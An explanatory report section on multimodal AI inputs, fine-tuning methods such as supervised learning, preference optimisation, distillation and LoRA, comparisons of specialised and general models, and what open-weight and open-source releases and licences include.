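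Screen control combines tool use with image input. The program takes a screenshot, the model outputs an instruction such as a click at certain coordinates, and the program carries it out and takes another screenshot. Anthropic limits images for Claude's high-resolution models to 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 4,784 tokens in total. A screenshot of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels therefore shrinks to 2,576 by 1,449, which is 92 × 52 patches and uses exactly 4,784 tokens. Claude's coordinates refer to the smaller image, so if it outputs (1,288, 724), the program has to multiply both numbers by about 1.49 to click the middle of the real screen.

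OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI estimated the times by simulation.

### One network or several

Leading developers' models differ in the kinds of input they accept. Google's first Gemini models could already take in text, images, audio and video, as *Gemini* (2023) describes. Gemini 4 Neon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced on 18 November in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, accepts all of these and PDF files, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*, which draws on Google's API documentation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists text as input and output, images as input only, and audio and video as unsupported. All of Anthropic's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, take in text and images and produce text, according to Anthropic's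 *Models overview*.

GPT-6 Astra produces only text, but a developer who asks it for a picture of a cat hugging an otter can get one. The model calls an image-generation tool, which passes the request to one of OpenAI's separate GPT Image models. People call both the model and the system around it "multimodal", though only the system produces pictures. Testers who examine GPT-6 Astra alone therefore learn nothing about the quality or safety of the pictures, and someone who obtained its weights would not get the image generator.

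Information can also be lost between models. If a voice assistant consists of a transcriber, a language model and a text-to-speech model, the language model receives the words without the tone of voice, which might have shown that the speaker was angry. A single network that takes in the sound could use both.

Google works on both approaches. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed the general Gemini models and separate models for images, video, music, live speech, transcription, computer use and robots. But Gemini Omni Flash, from May 2026, takes in text, images, audio and video and produces video with sound, according to Google DeepMind (2026). Google's stated goal for the Omni line, in *100 things we announced at I/O 2026*, is to "generate any output from any input", although the line began with video output only.

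### Where pictures and sound trail text

Leading models are now much better at reading text in a picture than at saying where it is. On a 2026 benchmark from Roboflow, a computer-vision company, GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% for transcribing text in images and 75.5% for locating it. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5% for locating text. Roboflow tested each configuration once, so small differences mean little, but GPT-6 Astra's 20-point gap is large. It also fits OpenAI's warnings to developers that its models struggle with exact positions, such as those of chess pieces, and may only approximate the number of objects in a picture. OpenAI says the models may also misread rotated text and graphs that distinguish lines by colour or style, and it considers them unsuitable for interpreting CT scans.

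Google's scores for Gemma 4 allow a rough comparison within one family. MMLU-Pro's exam questions are all text, while MMMU-Pro's come with pictures.

| Gemma 4 model | Image encoder | MMLU-Pro | MMMU-Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31B | 550 million parameters | 85.2 | 76.9 | 8.3 |
| 26B-A4B | 550 million parameters | 82.6 | 73.8 | 8.8 |
| 12B | None | 77.2 | 69.1 | 8.1 |
| E4B | 150 million parameters | 69.4 | 52.6 | 16.8 |
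| E2B | 150 million parameters | 60.0 | 44.2 | 15.8 |

The questions differ, so part of the gap may exist only because MMMU-Pro is harder. However, the gap is about twice as wide for the two smallest models. The 12B model has no encoder, but its gap is no wider than those of the larger models that have one.

Speech adds errors that typed text does not have, and a wrong word can change the question the model answers. In Google's tests, Gemma 4 12B got about 3% of words wrong when transcribing Italian and about 8% when transcribing French.

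### Multimodal and general-purpose

A model can handle several media without being general-purpose. A speech transcriber is multimodal because it turns sound into text, but it would do only that one job even with a trillion parameters. The European Commission's guidelines therefore exclude such a model from the EU's general-purpose category. Gemini Omni Flash takes in four media but outputs only video, so it is poorly suited to writing a contract or a computer program. DeepSeek-V3 handles only text but can translate, write programs and solve maths problems.

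The most capable Gemma 4 model, the 31B, has the best scores on nearly every test of text and pictures that Google reports, but it doesn't take audio, whereas the two smallest models do.

A text-only model can be a frontier model. The Frontier Model Forum, the Seoul commitments, Brundage and colleagues, and Anderljung and colleagues all define the term without requiring more than one medium. A compute threshold doesn't require this either, since text, image and audio tokens all count towards $D$ in the 6ND formula. A text-only model would be at a disadvantage under a relative definition if the benchmarks included pictures, and it could not attempt a screen-control test that supplied only screenshots.

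## Fine-tuned models: how they are made and when they beat general ones

Every leading model is fine-tuned in the literal sense, because its developer trained it further after pretraining. But people usually use "fine-tuned" for a finished model that somebody has adapted for a narrower use, such as answering one insurer's emails or writing code in one editor. The methods are largely the same as those the developer uses in post-training.

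### Examples, preferences and scores

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for a request $x$ and a good answer of $T$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_T$, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This is the pretraining loss, averaged over the answer's tokens. The program usually leaves the request's tokens out of the sum because the model needs to answer such requests, not write them. If every example answer begins with a claim number and a one-line verdict, training on each one makes that opening more likely, and a few hundred examples may be enough for the model to use it nearly every time.

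Writing good answers is slow, and judging them is often easier, which is the appeal of preference fine-tuning. A common method, direct preference optimisation, compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the model it started from:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The current model gives an answer probability $p$, the frozen copy gives it $p_0$, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models give the same probabilities, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

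In reinforcement fine-tuning, the training program compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model tries eight times to fix a bug, and two attempts pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The program then makes the tokens of each attempt more or less likely in proportion to those differences. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method works only where the starting model sometimes succeeds.

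### Distillation

In the simplest version of distillation, a developer sends many requests to a stronger model, the teacher, discards any answers that fail a check and runs supervised fine-tuning on the rest. This requires only the teacher's text, so it works through an API. Disputes have arisen over companies that copy closed models this way.

A developer who has the teacher's weights can copy more. At each position the teacher calculates a probability for every token on its list, but the text records only the token it picked. Say the teacher gives "large" 60% and "big" 30%, and picks "large". A student trained on the text learns nothing about "big" from that example. A student trained on the probabilities learns that "big" was a good choice too. The loss in this version is

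$$L = \sum_t \sum_v p_T(v) \log \frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over all the tokens on the list, $p_T$ is the teacher's probability and $p_S$ the student's. It reaches zero only when the two agree everywhere.

A model can even serve as the teacher for layers added to it. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, the American company behind a popular AI code editor, added small extra layers to its coding model and trained them to reproduce the main model's probabilities at every position. These layers predict several tokens ahead, and the main model checks the predictions, which is faster than producing the tokens one by one.

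The student learns only from the answers the developer collects. If those are all maths answers, it will learn little of the teacher's French. It will also learn any mistakes that pass the check.

### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight in a model, needs much more memory than the weights alone because it also stores the latest gradient and some running averages for each weight. It therefore usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, which the American start-up Thinking Machines published in September 2025.

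Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Their product $BA$ is the same size as $W_0$, so the correction can change all 16.8 million weights, but only in combinations of 16 patterns. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original until training begins. In practice, developers also multiply $BA$ by a constant.

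Together, the pairs of small matrices for all the layers make up an adapter. A company can keep one copy of the base model on a server, load dozens of adapters for different customers and answer all the customers' requests in the same batch.

LoRA also cuts the arithmetic by about a third. For a matrix with $N$ rows and columns, full fine-tuning takes $3N^2$ multiply-and-add steps per token, and a third of these are used to work out how to change the weights. LoRA skips that third for the frozen matrix but adds $6Nr$ steps for the adapter, where $r$ is the rank. In the example above, the total falls from 50.3 million steps to 33.9 million, which is 67% of the full fine-tuning total.

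Thinking Machines tested whether models learn as well with adapters, the cheaper method, as with full fine-tuning. Its researchers trained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families with adapters of rank 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, separately for every setting. On an instruction-following dataset and a reasoning dataset, the loss fell along almost the same curve with high-rank adapters as with full fine-tuning. With low-rank adapters, the loss followed that curve at first and then fell more slowly, apparently because the adapters had run out of capacity to store what the data contained.

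LoRA's match with full fine-tuning depended on details that earlier users had often got wrong. Adapters had to go on the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse, even with the same number of parameters. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning. In some settings, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning when the batches were large. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* confirms the main result on a small Qwen model with limited data.

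We can roughly estimate how much data an adapter can absorb from its number of parameters. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and text typically contains about 1 bit per token that a model cannot predict. Memorising 100 million tokens would therefore take around 50 million parameters. A rank-16 adapter on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 44 million, so rank 32 would be ample. A useful model needs even fewer parameters than this estimate, because it has to learn the patterns in its examples rather than memorise them.

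Reinforcement learning needs far less adapter capacity. In one maths experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. If each attempt supplies about one bit of information, namely whether the answer was right, the whole run supplies about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters did as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines ran its reinforcement learning tests only on maths, but the argument about bits should also apply to other tasks that end in a single score.

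### What a small job can change

Suppose a company adapts a 70-billion-parameter model with 100 million tokens of its own documents and correspondence, roughly the length of several hundred novels. By the 6ND formula, full fine-tuning takes

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{8} = 4.2 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The fine-tuning run would take about 29 GPU-hours at the 400 trillion operations per second that Meta got from each of its chips. At $3 an hour, that is less than $100, excluding failed attempts and the staff who prepare the data, who will probably cost far more than the chips. Pretraining the same model on 15.6 trillion tokens, the number used for Llama 3.1 405B, would take 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 156,000 times as much computation.

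A small amount of training can reliably change format and style, because a pretrained model can already write in many styles and the examples only have to make one of them the default. The same training can also teach a narrow skill, such as sorting claims into an insurer's 40 categories, if the skill draws on abilities the model already has.

Fine-tuning seldom adds broad knowledge or improves reasoning in general. In pretraining data, an important fact appears many times in different wordings. If a fact appears only twice in a fine-tuning set, the model may be able to repeat the sentence but not answer a question worded differently. The model may also learn to sound like an expert on a company's products without learning much about them. For facts, especially ones that change, it is usually better to have software find the relevant document and add it to the prompt.

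Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. Several studies cited in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* argue that it mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. One way to test this is to give the model $K$ attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once. If training only makes the model more consistent, its average score will rise while this best-of-$K$ score stays flat. Cursor found that both scores rose throughout training.

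We can infer little from that result about a $100 job, because Cursor's training was enormous. In eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice-president says the original model accounted for only about a quarter of the total compute. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute to adapt the model as Moonshot AI had used to make it. A $100 job, which also counts as fine-tuning, uses a tiny fraction of the base model's compute.

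### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at other tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same weights contribute to its French and its Python, but the loss measures only its performance on the new examples. If an update improves the insurer's emails but damages the French, the loss does not reflect the damage. Forgetting tends to get worse with longer training and with data that differs more from what the model learned before.

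Developers can limit forgetting by mixing general text into the new data, using a lower learning rate or adding a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. LoRA also seems to reduce forgetting, but to make the model learn less from the new data. Thinking Machines cites a 2024 paper on this trade-off, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman and colleagues.

Reinforcement learning can produce odd habits too, since it reinforces whatever raises the model's score. During Composer 2's training, the model began writing long passages of reasoning in its code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the command line. Cursor's engineers added extra rewards to correct these habits as they appeared.

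Whether forgetting matters depends on what the model is used for. A model that only sorts claims can do without French, but one that answers customers' emails may receive some in French. Companies can easily miss the loss because they tend to test an adapted model only on the task they adapted it for. Running the same broad set of tests before and after training would reveal it.

### Finance and medicine

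BloombergGPT was an early attempt to beat general models in one field. Bloomberg, the financial data company, announced the 50-billion-parameter model in March 2023. The company trained it from scratch rather than fine-tuning an existing model, and about half of the training data was financial documents, including some from Bloomberg's private archive. GPT-4, a much stronger general model, came out the same month. Researchers at Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan later compared the two on financial tasks, and GPT-4 won most of them despite BloombergGPT's specialized training. On questions that require calculations from company reports, GPT-4 scored about 76%, against 43% for BloombergGPT.

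That comparison doesn't show whether the financial training helped, because the two models differed in nearly every respect. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of medical training. They compared ten medical language models, each made by training an open model further on medical text, with the original models. They chose the best prompt for each model separately and counted a difference only if it was statistically significant.

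On questions about real clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models did better in 26.7% of the comparisons, tied in 16.7% and did worse in 56.7%. An earlier version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), tested seven models, mostly on exam-style questions, and found that the medical models did better in 12.1% of comparisons and worse in 38.2%.

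The researchers also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each test. The medical models then did better on questions of medical knowledge, but only by 1.6% on average, and had no significant advantage on clinical notes.

Earlier papers had reported larger benefits. Jeong and colleagues attribute this partly to weak comparisons, in which developers tested a medical model against unrelated models or used a single prompt that happened to suit their own. The training data probably mattered as well. Most of the medical models were trained on PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, which may already have been in the original models' training data. Clinical notes full of abbreviations and typing errors are also very different from journal articles, so the extra training may have made the models less suited to the text in the test.

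The study covers small and medium-sized models from 2023 and 2024, trained mostly on public text. It provides strong evidence against training a base model again on text it was already trained on, but little evidence about whether a hospital would benefit from training one on its own notes.

### Competitive programming

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) offers a clearer comparison between a specialised model and its general successor. It covers three OpenAI systems: o1, a general reasoning model; o1-ioi, a version of o1 specialised for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school pupils; and o3, the next general model.

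OpenAI specialised both the model and the system around it. It continued o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on difficult programming problems, which produced o1-ioi. For each part of a contest problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. Software ran them on 256 test inputs that the model had helped to generate, grouped the programs that gave identical outputs and ranked the groups. The system submitted at most 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

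| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score, 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 395.64 |

o3's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest website, was higher than those of 99.8% of competitors. A gold medal at the IOI took about 360 points out of 600. The specialised system reached 362.14 only when OpenAI later allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem.

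Specialising helped within one generation, raising o1's rating by 541 points. Only 134 of these came from the extra training. The other three-quarters of the gain came from the selection procedure, which does not change the model's weights. Then o3 did better without a procedure built for the contest. It often wrote a slow but simple program to check the answers of its fast one, a method it developed during reinforcement learning.

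The comparison is somewhat uneven. OpenAI trained o3 with far more compute than o1, and o3's training included programming, though it is a general model. OpenAI's staff also still used a simple selection rule at the IOI. They had o3 write 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most compute to generate. The specialist lost to a larger general model within months, and a company faces the same situation if it adapts a model shortly before a new release.

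Selection procedures also remained useful. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IOI with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Their method also generates many programs, groups them by behaviour and ranks the groups.

### Coding products built on open weights

Cursor's Composer models are the best recent evidence for specialising. Cursor built Composer 2, released in March 2026, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. It first continued pretraining on a mixture dominated by code. It then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks in a close imitation of its own product, with the tools the finished model would have. The score penalised length more heavily on short tasks, so the model learned to handle easy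 requests quickly and spend longer on hard ones.

To test whether the extra pretraining helped, Cursor gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of it, then trained each with the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also ended with higher rewards. This suggests that reinforcement learning benefits from knowledge that it could not easily provide on its own.

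Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, compared with 36.0% for its base model, Kimi K2.5, 58.2% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 63.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The results on public tests are more mixed. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists mainly of bug fixes in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7%. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% when Cursor tested it and 73.0% when Moonshot did, so the gain could be 8.6 points or only 0.7. On Terminal-Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks, Composer 2 scored about 11 to 14 points higher than Kimi K2.5.

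CursorBench has advantages over the public tests. Its tasks come from Cursor engineers' working sessions, and the instructions are short and vague, as they often are at work. The typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench. But Cursor trained Composer 2 on similar tasks with the same tools, so the test covers the kind of work the model should do best.

By mid-2026 Cursor had released Composer 2.5, again based on Kimi K2.5, and a revised test. It published scores with the average cost per task at each model's list price. "Max" and "Extra High" are settings for how long a model reasons.

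| Model | CursorBench 3.1 | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 Max | 72.9% | $18.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 Max | 64.8% | $11.02 |
| GPT-5.5 Extra High | 64.3% | $4.37 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.7% | $1.92 |
| Composer 2 | 52.2% | $0.56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.9% | $0.87 |

Composer 2.5 scored twice as high as its base model and came within about a point of GPT-5.5 for an eighth of the price. The best general model was still almost ten points ahead, at 33 times the cost. Sellers set their own list prices, so these are only a rough guide to what the models cost to run. Still, Composer 2.5 is probably cheap to run, because it used fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 Extra High and its base model has only 32 billion active parameters.

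The advantage was narrow, and part of it did not last. Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 82.7%, a much wider gap than on Cursor's own test. Within months of Composer 2's release, Moonshot's newer Kimi K2.7 Code scored slightly higher than it on CursorBench, although it cost more per task. Cursor stayed ahead of Moonshot, its supplier, by training again.

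SpaceX, a developer of general models, then bought Cursor, completing the purchase in August 2026. Cursor (2026) said that access to SpaceX's chips would give customers stronger models at lower cost. The two companies had already worked together on Grok 4.5, as Moon (2026) reported in July in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. On 30 November the Cursor product became Grok Build but kept the software that runs its coding agent, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

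### Protein design

Biology is a harder test for general models because proteins are unlike ordinary text. In 2025 OpenAI itself was building specialist models for biology. Its *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a small model trained on proteins and information about their evolution and function. The proteins it redesigned produced more than 50 times as much of certain stem-cell reprogramming markers as the natural versions, according to a passage quoted by oskarpearson in *OpenAI and Retro Biosciences Develop AI Model That Achieves 50x Improvement*. That comparison does not show how a general model would have done.

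OpenAI's results from November 2026 come closer to answering that. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to make. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target. The Chinese-language report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026) compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The gap is only a rough guide, because the two rates come from separate experiments and more than half of OpenAI's successes were on a single target.

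The general models did better at other tasks. They rewrote the parts of six small antibodies that grip the target, and 70% of the 182 new versions still attached. On MotifBench, a computer test of building a protein around a required fragment, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 reached 93% at fitting small molecules into proteins, compared with 50% for the specialist DiffDock-L. It also reports that the GPT-6 models are weak at predicting a whole protein's shape from its sequence and may have memorised parts of some tests.

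By late 2026, the best general model matched or beat specialist models in several computer tests of protein design, but the laboratory work still relied on specialists for two steps. A laboratory can also use both, because a general model can call a specialist as a tool, as GPT-6 Astra does with an image generator.

### When specialising pays

Private data is a good reason to fine-tune if it consists of examples of the work itself. A law firm might have 20,000 contracts with its partners' corrections to each. No general model has been trained on these, and the corrections show what the firm wants. Private facts are a weaker reason, since the model can look them up. The medical models had neither advantage, because most of their training text was public and resembled articles more than clinical work.

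The next best sign is a task that software can check. Cursor could score thousands of attempts by running tests, and OpenAI could do the same for contest problems. If nobody can reliably say which of two answers is better, reinforcement fine-tuning has little reliable signal to train on, and the company has to collect examples or preferences by hand.

Cost and speed favour a specialised model when the volume is high. At mid-2026 list prices, Composer 2.5 cost $3.04 less per task than GPT-5.5 at its "High" setting, which had almost the same score. If a company could achieve the same saving by spending $1 million on adaptation, it would recover the money after about 330,000 tasks. A large software firm might complete that many in weeks, but a small one never would. A company that adapts a model on Cursor's scale may also take on some of a model provider's legal duties, though a $100 adaptation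 is very unlikely to bring them.

Some organisations have to run a model on their own hardware, because their data must stay on site or because a factory machine has no reliable connection. They cannot use the best general models and have to choose among small ones, but fine-tuning or distillation can make a small model good enough at one job.

Outside these cases, a better prompt, a search tool or a selection procedure is usually worth trying first. These improvements mostly carry over when a new general model comes out, while an adapter fits only the model it was trained for. A company that does fine-tune can keep its examples and tests so that it can repeat the job on the next base model. Services such as Thinking Machines' Tinker, which *Fine-Tuning Simplified* describes, handle the hardware. Repeating a 29-GPU-hour job for every new release is easy, but few companies could afford to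 repeat a run as large as Composer 2's.

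## What is published when a model is called open

Cursor could build Composer 2 because Moonshot AI had put the weights of Kimi K2.5 online. A developer can publish much more than weights, or restrict what people do with them, and companies call nearly every combination "open". A model is open-weight if people can download its weights. An open-source model also comes with the freedoms and materials people need to use, study, change and share it, although experts disagree about how much of the training data those materials must include.

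### The parts of a release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists three groups of things a developer can release: the model itself, components that help outsiders analyse its risks, and components that help them replicate it. The groups overlap, since training data is useful for both analysis and replication.

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders run it on hardware they choose and change it by further training. Otherwise, they can use the model only through a product or an API, on the provider's terms and for as long as the provider offers it.

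The program that runs the weights is called the inference code. Moonshot AI uses its own attention design in 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers, so someone with the weights but not the code would have to rebuild the design from the technical report. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), the company also published fast attention routines, a communication library for mixture-of-experts models and tools for running AI agents at scale.

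Training code lets an outsider repeat the developer's procedure, on the same or different data, and see choices that a technical report may leave out. Code for fine-tuning reveals less. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced an 816-billion-parameter model in October 2026, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes software that others can use to run the model or train it further with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That software does not show how Meta pretrained the model.

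If the training data is published, outsiders can check what went into the model. They can search it for private information, copyrighted books or benchmark questions, whose presence would make a high score on that benchmark less impressive. With enough computing power, they can also remove part of the data, train again and compare the results. A description of the data allows much less. Meta's breakdown of Llama 3's data by type, for example, would not help a novelist find out whether Meta had used a particular book.

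Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights that the developer saved during training. Researchers can compare them to find out when a model acquired a fact or an ability, which the final weights alone don't show. They can also restart training from one of them.

Evaluation results let people compare models before downloading one. They are more useful when published with the test code and the model's raw answers, because scores depend on how the tester runs the model. Moonshot AI and Cursor, for example, got different results for Kimi K2.5. In the notes to its K3 results, Moonshot names the agent software it used in many of the tests. It also discloses that Claude Fable 5 used a fallback on 35% of the tasks in one coding test, which may have lowered Claude's score.

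The licence sets out what people may do with the published material. If a file has no licence, someone who downloads it may have no legal right to copy, change or sell it.

### Why weights are not source code

Programmers write ordinary software as source code, and a compiler turns that into a program that computers can run but people can hardly read. Programmers therefore read the source to understand the program, and they change the program by editing the source and compiling it again.

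No single file lets developers both modify a language model and see how it came about. Developers fine-tune a model by changing its weights directly, but the weights do not show how the model was made. Suppose a model gives the wrong capital for Mongolia. Someone with the weights can train it to give the right one, but there is no faulty line to look up, and the weights do not show which documents led to the error.

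The Open Source Initiative's FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, compares language models with the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. People wrote the kernel's source code, others can read it, and anyone can use it to reliably rebuild the running program. But even a model's own developers find it hard to repeat a training run exactly. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who created an index of AI models' openness, call the weights "the most inscrutable component".

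### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative is a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software and approves licences that satisfy it. That definition requires source code in the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program. Nobody had a clear answer to what the preferred form was for AI, so the organisation consulted developers and researchers, and released its Open Source AI Definition 1.0 in October 2024. Under the definition, everyone must be free to:

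- use the system for any purpose without asking permission
- study how it works and inspect its components
- modify it for any purpose, including to change its output
- share it, with or without modifications, for any purpose

To make these freedoms usable, the developer has to provide the parameters, "data information", and the complete source code for training and running the system, including any code used to process and filter the data. These requirements apply whether the developer offers a whole system, a model or just weights. "Open-source weights", in the Initiative's sense, therefore have to come with training code and data information, while open weights need not.

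Data information is a compromise in which the developer must describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, but does not have to release all of it. The description must cover all the data, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list any data that is publicly available or that others can obtain, even for a fee, and say where to get it.

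Critics object that a description of the training data cannot replace the data itself. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports the view that a language model is truly open source only if the underlying data is too. In a comment on jacobhaimes's *Open source AI is a lie, but it doesn't have to be*, Remmelt argues that without the data nobody can train the model again, and people end up "fine-tuning a black box".

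The Open Source Initiative replies that the law often lets developers train on data they may not pass on. Hospitals cannot publish patient records, for example, and a book that is out of copyright in one country may still be protected in another. If open-source developers could use only data they could share, they would be confined to a tiny niche while their closed competitors trained on everything else. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, welcomed the compromise because it avoids disqualifying a lot of otherwise open work. Mozilla is also trying to make open datasets more common.

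The reply is more convincing about rebuilding a model than about inspecting one. With a good description of the training data, a second hospital could assemble similar records of its own patients and train a comparable model. But it could not find out from the description whether the first model had memorised a patient's name, or whether the answers to a medical exam were in the training data. Almost no one can retrain a large model, but a researcher with modest equipment can search a dataset for a sentence. For most outsiders, then, the main loss from withheld data is that they cannot inspect it.

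The Initiative's explanations are somewhat stricter than the definition. The definition requires a list of public data and where to find it, but the explanations add that a developer must share any data that the law allows others to copy, modify and reshare. The developer can substitute a description only for data that can't be shared, such as personal information.

Volunteers tested the definition on existing models before its release. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible licences, or both. These results are not certifications, because the Initiative reviews legal documents but not individual AI systems.

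### Classes and gradients

Some researchers prefer degrees of openness to a single pass mark. Solaiman describes six levels of access, each with examples from 2018 to 2022:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system, as with DeepMind's language model Gopher.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer releases it in steps. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019.
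3. Hosted: people use it through an interface on the developer's servers, as with the image generator Midjourney.
4. Cloud-based or API: outside software can send it requests and sometimes fine-tune it, as with GPT-3.
5. Downloadable: people can get the model, but the developer withholds other components, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: every component is available, as with EleutherAI's GPT-J.

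Open-weight models are at level 5 and fully open models at level 6. Staged release is hard to place in this order because it describes a schedule, and a model can move between the other levels over time. For instance, Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API before publishing the weights (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). A model can also change level unintentionally, as when the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its first hosted release in 2022.

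*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) looks at the components instead. It lists 17 and sorts releases into three classes, each of which includes the requirements of the one below:

- Class III, Open Model, requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and short documents describing the model and its data.
- Class II, Open Tooling, adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data.
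- Class I, Open Science, adds a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them and intermediate checkpoints.

The Open Source Initiative based a draft checklist for its definition on this framework. The final definition falls between Classes II and I, since it requires the data-preparation code but not all the data.

The framework allows developers to publish different amounts but is strict about licences. Kimi K3 came with weights, a technical report and useful code, but it does not qualify even for Class III because its licence restricts some commercial users. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld give credit for partial openness in their index, which grades 15 features of each model under availability, documentation and access. They compare this to ranking countries by press freedom, which also has several components.

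### What the licences allow

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences are short, permissive software licences that the Open Source Initiative has approved. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under its *Modified MIT License*, which adds one condition to the MIT text. Meta wrote its own, longer contract, the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025).

| Clause | MIT or Apache 2.0 | Modified MIT (Kimi K2) | Llama 4 |
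|---|---|---|---|
| Notices in copies | Keep the copyright notice and licence | Same as MIT | Include the agreement and Meta's attribution notice |
| Branding | None | Show "Kimi K2" in any product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Show "Built with Llama" when distributing the model or a product that contains it |
| Names of derived models | Free choice | Free choice | Must begin with "Llama" if distributed |
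| Very large companies | Same rights as everyone | Same rights, with the branding rule | Over 700 million monthly users: must ask Meta, which may refuse |
| Permitted uses | Any | Any | Only those that Meta's use policy allows |
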